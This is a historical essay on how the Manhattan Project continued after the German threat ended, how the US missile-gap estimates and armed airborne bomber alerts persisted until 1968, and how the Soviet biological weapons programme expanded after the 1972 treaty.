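The firmest evidence came from Alsos, an intelligence mission of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe and seized laboratories, documents and people. Its members entered Strasbourg late in 1944 and, according to a 2005 note in The New York Review of Books, found evidence there that the Germans had no large-scale bomb project. In late November Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time.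 He based this on captured papers, laboratory inspections, interviews with scientists and tests of river water for radioactivity.

Goudsmit himself wanted further confirmation. Historians disagree about when Groves accepted the finding. Groves's biographer Stan Norris dates this to about the start of December, in a comment below Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012). Wellerstein thinks Groves kept some doubt until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had captured the German scientists and their materials. That April, Alsos found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near the German town of Stassfurt. Groves wrote to the army's chief of staff that the capture seemed to definitely rule out a German atomic bomb in this war. Germany surrendered on 8 May.

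The ore settled the question about raw material that Groves had raised with Dill. Uncertainty about Germany had served as a reason to continue the project for more than a year, but Groves had already decided to go ahead whatever the answer. The physicist Nina Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, quotes Groves's record of a conversation with the undersecretary of war on 27 March 1945. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead".

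### Whether the work slowed

There is little sign that the work slowed after Strasbourg. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bombs, testified in 1954 that he did not think its staff had ever worked harder to save time than between Germany's surrender and the bombing of Japan. The project's total workforce did shrink after peaking at roughly 125,000 in mid-1944, but this was because builders were finishing the factories that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs.

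Alsos also kept growing after it had answered its main question. It began with fewer than 20 people and had 114 by the end of the war in Europe. By the time it entered Germany in February 1945, it had taken on a second aim of keeping German scientists and nuclear materials away from the Soviet Union, then an American ally. On 15 March, at Groves's request, 612 American bombers destroyed a plant north of Berlin because it lay in the planned Soviet zone and American troops could not reach it first.

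Senior officials also had reputations to protect. Arjun Makhijani, who examined the declassified records in 1995, argues that by late 1944 the project had momentum that no longer depended on Germany. Members of Congress wanted to know why it had the highest priority for scarce wartime materials. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, joked that if the project succeeded nobody would investigate it, and if it failed nobody would investigate anything else. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt that a failure would bring "relentless investigation and criticism". In his conversation with the undersecretary that month, Groves said flinching from using the bomb would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

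Byrnes's letter and Groves's note were written at the time, so they are better evidence of motive than anything people remembered decades later. They do not show that fear of an inquiry was the main reason for continuing the project, because both men could also have believed that the bomb would shorten the war.

Most of the scientists knew less than their leaders. Norris says Groves tried to limit how many of them heard the news about Germany, to keep them working. Glenn Seaborg, whose team had first isolated plutonium, told Makhijani that he and his colleagues expected Germany to be the target until it surrendered, and Hans Bethe, the head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, said the same. But Wellerstein believes that Los Alamos scientists had worked out by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target. Everyone knew the German threat was over on 8 May 1945, almost ten weeks before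 the first test.

### Why Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat was the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons, according to the US Department of Energy's biography *Joseph Rotblat*. He described his decision in a 1985 article, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has published a long extract from it as *Rotblat Account*.

Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos early in 1944 and quickly began to doubt that he should be there. The Americans had enormous resources and no enemy bombing their factories, yet they were still a long way from a bomb. Germany was losing the war and could hardly be doing better. Compton had also guessed at German progress from what his own side knew, but he reached the opposite conclusion because in 1942 the Americans did not yet know how hard the job was. By 1944 any scientist at Los Alamos could see the difficulties and treat them as evidence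 about German progress, without access to secret intelligence.

Rotblat stayed for most of the year because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. Then James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to leave. Security officers accused him, in a thick file, of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, though he had broken a rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe. The officers let him go on condition that he told nobody why. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

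Rotblat published this account four decades later, so it needs some care. In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989, he was certain that Chadwick had told him the news about the German bomb project in October 1944, before Alsos reached Strasbourg. The Department of Energy puts the conversation in November, and the New York Review note links it to the Strasbourg finding. October is possible, because British intelligence had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. Either way, Rotblat left soon after hearing the news.

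His motives are harder to settle. Rotblat himself warned readers that he had left out personal matters, and that they were not unimportant. His biographer Andrew Brown argues that he left partly because the British pushed him out. In Wellerstein's account of Brown's argument, Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris and see their old boss, a known Communist. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing the non-British members of his team, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. Brown also notes that for several years after the war Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic programme. Wellerstein still regards Rotblat's ethical convictions as deep and obvious. Rotblat probably did leave because his reason for working on the bomb had gone, but he also had less to keep him there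 than most of his colleagues.

### What Groves said about the Soviets

Rotblat also reported a remark that Groves made over dinner at Chadwick's house in March 1944. According to the 1985 article, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, although Rotblat added that he might not have the exact words. In a 1986 interview quoted by the Department of Energy, Rotblat recalled Groves calling this "the whole purpose" of the project. In 1989 he told Sherwin that Groves had described it as only one of the purposes.

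If the Soviet Union was the whole purpose, the project's leaders were using the German threat as a pretext from early on. If the Soviet Union was only one purpose among several, Groves already had another reason to continue when the German threat ended. Brown thinks the story is not implausible. Wellerstein agrees, since American leaders would naturally have seen the Soviet Union as the next rival, but finds something "too perfect" about it.

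Groves's own testimony supports the gist. In 1954, at the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, he said that he had regarded Russia as an enemy from about two weeks after taking charge of the project, and had run it on that basis. He may have exaggerated, because at the height of the Cold War it reflected well on him to have distrusted Russia so early. But the two men's accounts together make it likely that Groves had the Soviets in mind by 1944. The stronger claim, that Germany had never mattered, does not fit his letter to Dill or his relief at finding the ore.

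The remark was probably not why Rotblat left. Norris points out that he stayed for another eight months, and according to the New York Review note, Rotblat said the remark had shocked him but was not the deciding factor.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked in 1985 why colleagues who had also joined because of Germany did not leave as he had. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the theoretical predictions were right, and meant to wait until after the test to join the debate about using the bomb. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off their objections until peace came. A few agreed the project should have stopped but feared that speaking out alone would harm their careers. Rotblat thought all these people were a minority, and that most scientists were content to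 let others decide how to use their work.

He was hardly a neutral observer of the people who had stayed, and security officers had forbidden him to discuss the question with them at the time. His list came from earlier conversations and from much later ones, when his colleagues knew what the bomb had done. It is a good guide to the kinds of reasons people gave, but it doesn't reliably show how many people held each one.

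Some scientists put off deciding whether to stay on the project until the bomb had been built and tested, and others until the war was over, by which time it had been used. By then they had lost most of their influence, because the project needed their work far more before the test than after it.

Richard Feynman, a young theorist at Los Alamos who later won a Nobel Prize, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that he first refused to join the project. He went back to his thesis for about three minutes, then began pacing the floor at the thought of Hitler with a bomb, and joined for that reason. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out* (1981), a BBC film, he calls it immoral that he did not reconsider when Germany's defeat removed that reason. He says the thought never occurred to him because he had committed himself to a project, everyone was working very hard on it, and people in that position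 keep trying to succeed.

If Feynman remembered correctly, he stopped asking whether the work was still justified. He did not persuade himself of anything false about Germany or look for a new justification, so his case differs from the biased search for justifications that Kunda described. An observer looking for bad arguments would have found none to criticise.

The pace of work may have contributed. Byers describes Chicago as less hurried than Los Alamos, since scientists there had largely solved their main problems by 1944. They organised seminars about the bomb's consequences, despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes. In June 1945 a Chicago committee under the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before considering military use. The two laboratories also had different people and security rules, so the comparison is only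 weak evidence that pace mattered.

### Wilson's meeting

Robert Wilson, who led a research division at Los Alamos, questioned the project's purpose while doing so could still have mattered. In a 1982 interview, *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, he recalled putting up notices some time between January and April 1945 for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers, but Wilson went ahead and invited Oppenheimer to come. About twenty people met to discuss why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

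Oppenheimer dominated the discussion. He pointed out that governments were about to meet in San Francisco to found the United Nations, and asked whether they should do so without knowing about the bomb. The scientists already suspected that the army would keep the weapon secret after the war if it could. They agreed that they should finish the bomb and demonstrate it, so that countries could plan the peace knowing it existed.

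This was a serious argument, and some of those present had worried about secrecy before Oppenheimer spoke. But he was responsible for finishing the bomb, and his argument replaced a reason that had expired with one that supported the same work. The new reason also had a deadline. The San Francisco conference opened on 25 April 1945 and delegates signed the charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first test, so the bomb could no longer inform the founding of the United Nations. Nobody seems to have called a second meeting to ask whether the new reason had lapsed too, though part of it still held because a demonstration could influence later agreements.

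Wilson later called the group's conclusion a rationalisation. *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019), a collection of quotations on the blog Word and Silence, includes his comment that he had thought he was fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly". He later said he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany was defeated, and that he could not understand why he hadn't. He gave up his security clearance after the war. In 1982 he could not date his own meeting to within three months, so hindsight may also have influenced his account of the arguments.

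Many veterans of the project had no such regrets. In *The Day after Trinity*, a documentary about Oppenheimer, the physicist Freeman Dyson recalls that some of them were angry when Oppenheimer said that physicists had known sin. They thought they had done honest technical work to win a war, and were no guiltier than anyone else who had made weapons for it.

### The war with Japan

These veterans could point out that the war had not ended. Allied troops were still fighting on Okinawa in June 1945, and planners expected massive loss of life in an invasion of Japan's main islands, due to begin on 1 November. Someone who believed the bomb could prevent that invasion had a strong reason to finish the bomb, whatever had happened in Germany. Rotblat acknowledged that many colleagues changed their minds for this reason, after learning how cruelly Japan treated its prisoners.

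Planners had also considered Japanese targets long before Strasbourg. On 5 May 1943 the committee that oversaw the project discussed where to use the first bomb, and its members generally favoured a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, in the Pacific. In the second half of that year the project chose the B-29, which the air force did not intend to use in Europe, to carry the bomb. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan after mature consideration. Groves told Stimson in April 1945 that the target "was always expected to be Japan".

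Makhijani treats the 1943 discussion as an early, speculative exercise. The committee preferred a Japanese target partly because it feared that, if the first bomb failed to explode, the Germans would be better able than the Japanese to learn from the wreckage. Wellerstein thinks Roosevelt might have used a bomb on Germany if one had been ready early in 1945. Groves's "always" therefore makes the plan sound more settled than it was. But the records show that the project's leaders had never wanted the bomb only as a deterrent. As early as March 1942, Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told him that using the bomb might decide the war and that it would be very serious if the enemy got it first.

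The leaders had several reasons for building the bomb, and the end of the German threat removed only one of them. That threat had been the only reason for Rotblat and many other scientists, who did not know that the leaders had others. Bethe was amazed to learn in 1995 what the committee had discussed in 1943.

The leaders recognised that the change was important. In June 1943 Bush told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany. On 1 June 1945, after Germany's surrender, the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and advisers, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Compton, considered a demonstration and wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Historians still dispute whether the bombings of Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki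 on 9 August were necessary to end the war.

But these discussions were about how to use a nearly finished bomb. There is no record of a similar discussion, after the German threat had gone, about whether to keep building it. In such a review, the leaders might well have decided to continue because of Japan, but they would have had to say openly that they were no longer building a deterrent. That would have given scientists who had joined on that understanding a chance to leave. Instead, the purpose changed without a new decision, and most of the people doing the work found out afterwards.

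### Safety at the Trinity test

The race could also have affected how much danger the project accepted. The best case to examine is Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Germany had surrendered in May, but the test still had a deadline. President Truman was to meet Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, outside Berlin, from 17 July, and his advisers wanted to know beforehand whether the bomb worked. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that he had felt incredible pressure to test the bomb before that meeting.

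Thunderstorms crossed the test site during the night. Rain could wash radioactive dust out of the bomb's cloud and onto people nearby, and lightning threatened the electrical equipment. Jack Hubbard, the project's chief meteorologist, had preferred dates later that week. Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the test from 4 a.m. to 5.30, when conditions had improved, but they did not wait for one of those dates.

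The project took precautions against fallout, the radioactive dust that settles from the cloud. Two of its physicists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, had warned about it in the months before the test. Monitors with radiation meters waited in the surrounding area, and soldiers with trucks stood ready to evacuate people. Groves told the governor of New Mexico that martial law might be necessary. But nobody warned the residents, because the test was secret. Afterwards, in a canyon where readings were among the highest, monitors found a family living in a house the monitors had not known about. They did not evacuate the family.

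Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, wrote to Groves that the dust had potentially been a very serious hazard over a wide area. He considered the site too small for another test of that size and recommended a site with nobody living within at least 150 miles.

This is not a clear case of a safety standard giving way, because nobody had tested an atomic bomb before and Groves had no established fallout limit to relax. The people who decided how much fallout was acceptable also needed the test to happen by a certain date, and they made the decision in the last weeks. They had another reason to hurry besides Potsdam, since people were dying every day in the war with Japan. A belief that Germany was more dangerous cannot explain the choice of 16 July, because Germany was no longer a rival. The project had kept the pace of its race with Germany, but its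 deadline now came from the Potsdam conference.

More direct evidence of wartime risk-taking comes from inside the laboratory. In recollections collected by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, a theorist said that experimenters at Los Alamos often took risks that people would accept only under the pressure of a war. Some went on taking them in peacetime. In May 1946 Louis Slotin, a physicist there, was bringing two halves of a metal shell together around a plutonium core when the upper half slipped. The burst of radiation killed him nine days later. In *Murray Peshkin's Interview*, Peshkin, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, recalls that the experimenters had agreed to raise only the lower half, so that a slip would separate the pieces, but Slotin was lowering the upper one. Peshkin was not in the room and did not know why Slotin did this, but the war had been over for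 nine months and the experiment was no longer urgent because of an enemy.

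## The missile gap and bombers kept in the air with nuclear weapons, 1957–1968

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. For the next four years many Americans believed that Soviet ICBMs would soon greatly outnumber American ones, a difference known as the "missile gap". By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped to show that there was no gap. By then the US Air Force had begun keeping bombers in the air with live hydrogen bombs, so that a surprise attack could not destroy all of them on the ground. It accepted the risk of crashes because it thought the Soviet threat was worse, and the flights continued until 1968.

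Unlike the German atomic bomb, Soviet missiles existed. The argument was over their number, which left more room for both honest error and convenient beliefs.

### The forecasts

National Intelligence Estimates were secret American reports that the CIA wrote with the intelligence branches of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force. An agency that disagreed could say so in a footnote.

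In a special estimate in December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the CIA (1957) and its partners expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and thought it could have 500 two or three years later. The CIA's next estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1958), moved the first ten missiles to 1959 and the 500 to 1961 or 1962. It also stated that its figures of 100 and 500 missiles were arbitrary, chosen to show what Soviet industry could manage, and that there was no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy them. People easily read such figures as predictions. In 1959 the secretary of defense, Neil McElroy, told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

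Late in 1959 the estimators began to forecast what the Soviets would probably do. A panel of missile experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by that summer, but there had been only 25, so the panel concluded that the programme was deliberate and not a crash effort. The estimators also began to count launchers, because a missile cannot be fired without one. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* that the agencies had largely agreed until then, but that their figures now began to diverge. A foreign government's intentions are much vaguer than the capacity of its factories, which is partly an engineering question, and each agency could judge those intentions from its own view of the Soviet Union.

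Four later estimates forecast the number of Soviet ICBM launchers: *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960), *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961). The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from a CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The actual numbers, which analysts worked out later in the 1960s, come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history.

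| Date and source of forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, main estimate | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
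| June 1961, Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 (in September) | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| **Actual number** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

In February 1960, the main US estimate of Soviet missile launchers for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The lowest estimate that August, from the Army and Navy, was still twelve times too high. The Air Force forecast the fastest growth in the later years, and in June 1961 it expected about 1,450 launchers by 1966.

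The agencies had recently made a similar mistake about aircraft. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compared two successive estimates of Soviet heavy bombers. The 1957 estimate forecast 400 to 600 of them by 1960, but a year later the forecast for the same date was 100 to 200.

### Who gained from the figures

The Air Force operated most of the country's long-range nuclear weapons, and a large Soviet missile force was a strong argument for buying more of them. The Army and Navy competed with it for the defence budget. Parkinson and Potter write that the August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which served the short-term interests of individual services. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a volume the CIA published with the Kennedy Library, list biased analysis among the causes of the missile gap, along with Soviet secrecy and deception.

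But the Army and Navy had an interest in low figures, and their figures were the closest to the truth. The convenient belief was also the more accurate one in the corruption game. We can learn more from how each service treated missing evidence than from what it stood to gain.

In the spring of 1960 a working group examined about 95 places where the Soviets might have been deploying ICBMs. It could confirm only the known test range at Tyuratam. Four other places were possible, twelve were undetermined, and the rest were doubtful or worse. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a programme of the predicted size would need as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and the agencies had seen no sign of either. The Army argued in a footnote that much of the evidence was negative, and that the main estimate was too high because it dismissed this evidence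 as insufficient.

The Air Force replied that the Soviets were extremely secretive and that American spy planes had seen little of the country. Both points were true, and the flights stopped after the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960. But in June 1961 the Air Force cited the lack of coverage as one reason its figure was higher than the main estimate. By that reasoning, a failure to find missiles could hardly ever lower the figure. General Groves had treated doubts about the German bomb in much the same way.

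The Air Force was also slow to let others check its evidence. It briefed the heads of the other agencies on a long list of suspected launch sites but did not give the supporting data to the committee of missile specialists. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to write to his own service to request the briefing.

Politicians also found the missile gap useful. Senators Lyndon Johnson, Stuart Symington and John F. Kennedy, who all sought the 1960 Democratic presidential nomination, supported the generals who challenged President Eisenhower's defence policy. When CIA director Allen Dulles presented lower forecasts to the Senate in January 1960, Johnson demanded to know why he had changed the yardstick. Dulles then faced hours of hostile questions for saying that the danger was smaller than people thought.

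The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gained from the exaggeration too. In February 1959 he claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told them in 1961 that the missile force was practically nonexistent and that Khrushchev wanted others to believe otherwise.

These interests explain only part of the error. In a 1968 review included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Stoertz says the estimates "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects, and blames poor evidence, the shock of Sputnik and America's own lack of experience with missiles. He had taken part in the work he was reviewing, so he had reason to prefer an innocent explanation. But the agencies had largely agreed on the early figures, before their interests divided them. The Soviets also kept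 testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so analysts understandably assumed they would deploy it widely. But it was too cumbersome, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile.

British analysts had very similar raw intelligence and made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs, apparently because they started from different assumptions. They did less well on Soviet medium-range missiles, so they were not simply better at the job.

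### How the estimate came down

In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable photographs of Soviet territory from space. In March 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NIE 11-8-61* (1961) recorded that President Kennedy's new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, was extremely interested in having all the evidence on Soviet missiles re-examined. The resulting estimate in June was still 50 to 100 launchers.

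That summer, satellites photographed ICBM complexes that closely resembled installations at the Soviet test ranges. Analysts now knew what to look for, and found that many suspected areas had no such complexes. By September they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. Together with Penkovsky's reports and information on Soviet tests, the photographs led to the 21 September estimate of 10 to 25 launchers. Day says in *Of myths and missiles* that definitive proof came only with a satellite mission late in 1961.

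The Air Force dissented again. New evidence led it to cut its figure for mid-1961 from 200 to 120 and then to 50 within thirteen months. Each figure was still above the main estimate, and the Air Force revised its view less than the CIA did.

The United States was actually ahead in ICBMs, and the government soon said so in public. In *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Reeves describes how Kennedy edited, line by line, the October speech in which Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric told business leaders how powerful America's nuclear forces were.

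### The case for keeping bombers in the air

General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the Air Force's nuclear bombers, began regular airborne alerts in 1958, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome*. A three-month trial that autumn showed that B-52 bombers could take turns flying so that some were always in the air. SAC eventually kept up to twelve armed bombers in the air around the clock, according to Nukestrat, a website on nuclear weapons policy.

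SAC kept bombers in the air so that some would survive a surprise attack. Soviet bombers would take hours to arrive, so American crews on the ground would probably have time to take off. A missile attack might give them fifteen minutes, or no warning at all if the radars missed it. According to the February 1960 estimate, 400 to 500 Soviet launchers could severely damage SAC's bases in mid-1961. Even then, the Soviets would have to expect retaliation from the bombers already in the air, as well as from surviving missiles, submarines and aircraft carriers. If Soviet leaders understood this, they had less reason to attack. Given the numbers the planners believed, this was a good argument for keeping bombers in the air.

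The case for keeping armed bombers in the air was much weaker given the real number of Soviet missiles. US intelligence agencies thought that only 40–65% of Soviet ICBMs would work, so a first salvo from the four launchers that existed would have landed about two warheads. Those could have destroyed two cities, but not the Strategic Air Command. Even the September 1961 estimate, which was still too high, implied that only about 4 to 16 warheads would land.

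The Air Force knew that the flights were dangerous. Air Force Magazine (2011) describes a series of accidents, beginning in 1950, on training, ferry and alert flights. In October 1959 a B-52 carrying two nuclear weapons collided with its tanker over Kentucky while refuelling, and eight men died. Engineers had designed the bombs to require several steps before a nuclear explosion, so a crash was unlikely to cause one. But every bomb contained conventional explosives, which could go off on impact and scatter plutonium.

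SAC had flown more than 6,000 of these missions by early 1961. Twelve flights a day come to almost 4,400 a year. Even at an illustrative loss rate of one aircraft per 10,000 flights, SAC would lose an armed bomber about every two years and three months.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

Just after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert began leaking fuel from its right wing. The wing failed as the crew tried to return to their base near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up. Three of the eight men aboard died. Two 3.8-megaton hydrogen bombs fell out. One hit a field at high speed and broke apart, and part of it is still in the ground. The other came down by parachute and completed several of the steps that normally arm it. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. The switch worked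 as designed, so the accident can also count as a success for its designers, but they had not meant the bomb to depend on one switch. Seven weeks later, another B-52 on airborne alert ran out of fuel and crashed in California with two nuclear weapons, neither of which exploded.

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 approached its tanker too fast over the Spanish coast. The refuelling boom struck the bomber, and both aircraft broke up. All four men on the tanker and three of the seven on the bomber were killed. Three of the four hydrogen bombs fell on land around the village of Palomares, where the conventional explosives in two of them went off and spread plutonium over farmland. The fourth sank in the Mediterranean, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover it from a depth of 870 metres. In a similar collision over Kentucky six years earlier, the bombs' explosives had not gone off.

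The third aircraft crashed on 21 January 1968 near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. A crew member had put foam cushions near a heating vent, and they caught fire. Six of the seven men survived after abandoning the aircraft. It hit the sea ice with four hydrogen bombs aboard, and the conventional explosives in all four went off, contaminating the ice with plutonium. Greenland belonged to Denmark, whose official policy banned nuclear weapons on its territory.

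This bomber was also part of the airborne alert, but its special task was to circle near Thule and watch the base's early-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, SAC could tell an attack from a broken cable. The task was useful, but the aircraft didn't need to carry hydrogen bombs to do it.

### Whether anyone reconsidered the flights

The estimate of 21 September 1961 described the Soviet ICBM force as "only a limited threat to US-based nuclear striking forces". This removed much of the reason for keeping bombers in the air. But University of Toronto Libraries' *Chrome Dome*, a guide to declassified records, dates the start of the best-known airborne alert operation, Chrome Dome, to 6 November 1961. SAC therefore began a new phase of the flights less than seven weeks after the lower estimate, despite any review officials may have held that autumn.

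Officials could have found reasons to continue the flights. The Soviets were expected to deploy a better missile in 1962, satellites had not yet photographed the whole country, and a crisis over Berlin made war seem possible. SAC also described the flights as "indoctrination", meaning crew training. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, SAC was able to put many more bombers in the air at short notice. These reasons were respectable but weaker than a threat from hundreds of missiles, and crews could have trained without live bombs.

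The first serious accident did not end the flights. By January 1963 McNamara was telling other officials that the country had barely escaped a nuclear explosion in North Carolina, but the armed flights continued for another five years.

McNamara proposed ending the airborne alert flights in 1966, the year of the Palomares accident. He argued that the early-warning radars were now complete, that missiles had made the airborne bombers unnecessary, and that ending the flights would save about $123 million a year. Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and the two sides compromised on four bombers a day. SAC assigned one of the four to watch Thule and didn't tell civilian officials, because it decided they had no need to know.

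The day after the Thule crash, the Pentagon ordered the nuclear weapons removed from the aircraft. McNamara had made his arguments two years earlier, so the timing suggests that the accident prompted the order.

### When the Soviet missiles did arrive

Defenders of the airborne alert could say that the Air Force had been wrong mainly about the timing of the Soviet missile buildup. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers rose from 38 in mid-1962 to 91 a year later. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number at 205 to 235 in mid-1964 and forecast 250 to 350 for mid-1965. By the autumn of 1968 there were about 900, and within two years the Soviet force was larger than the American one. A surprise missile attack on SAC's bases was therefore far more feasible when the flights ended than when Chrome Dome began.

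The CIA and its partners had meanwhile made the opposite mistake of underestimating the Soviets. In March 1963 the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) reported no evidence that the Soviets were trying even to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons. A government that cancelled all its precautions because of this estimate would have regretted it, since satellite photographs could show existing launchers but not a decision to build more.

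Still, the return of the threat did not restore the case for airborne bombers, because the United States had other weapons that could survive an attack. By 1967 it had 1,054 ICBMs, 1,000 of them Minuteman missiles in underground silos, and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles. A dozen bombers in the air added little to that. McNamara was consistent in trying to stop the flights just as the Soviet force was growing quickly, because the need for them depended on what else could survive an attack as well as on the number of Soviet missiles.

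The missile gap partly explains the size of this American force. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, quotes McNamara's later defence that the decision to build so many missiles was "necessitated by a lack of accurate information". This defence is stronger for the orders placed before September 1961 than for the later ones. The government settled on 1,000 Minutemen well after learning that the Soviets had very few ICBMs, although it still could not know how many they would build. It refused Air Force requests for considerably more Minutemen.

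The American missiles may also have helped cause the Soviet build-up. The June 1961 estimate had predicted that Soviet plans for the mid-1960s would depend partly on how many protected missiles the United States acquired. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to want a large force, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962, so nobody can say how many missiles they would have built if the United States had stopped at a few hundred.

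## The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, a few months after its leaders had secretly decided to expand their own programme. For the next twenty years Soviet security officers told the programme's scientists that the Americans were cheating too.

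The Soviet belief that the United States had an offensive biological weapons programme was true until 1969, but false after the Americans ended the programme. To correct it, Soviet leaders had to notice that a real danger had gone, which is harder than working out that one had never existed.

The fullest account is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The official files remain closed, so Leitenberg and Zilinskas relied heavily on interviews with scientists who had worked in the programme. The scientists had rarely seen how leaders made decisions, and they had some reason to prefer a version of events in which they had been defending their country.

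### A renunciation and a secret decision

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969, which the Soviet Union opposed at first but accepted in 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that the United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the final text and dropped two parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections. As a result, countries could break the treaty with little risk of discovery and had no agreed way to prove they were complying.

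According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation with a civilian cover. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the 2012 history puts the programme's staff at 65,000. When the Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

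Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that the Soviet programme was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it (cited in Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The programme might therefore have closed at about the same time as the American one.

### What Soviet scientists heard about the Americans

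Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed former scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In slides published by CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg summarises what scientists at the defence ministry's institutes heard: "US is doing it; your job is to defend the Motherland." Biopreparat scientists heard the same claim but never saw evidence for it, and some found the briefings slanted.

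The claim was easy to believe. In August 1967, a secret Soviet decree had reviewed what was then good evidence of a large American programme and called for matching preparations. The United States later destroyed its weapons in front of journalists, but this did little to persuade Soviet officials. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team to former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion of the laboratories into cancer research centres had hardly begun, so the visitors saw a building much as the US Army had left it. The visit came after the Soviet decision to expand and cannot have caused it, but a fuller one might have given Soviet leaders a reason to reconsider.

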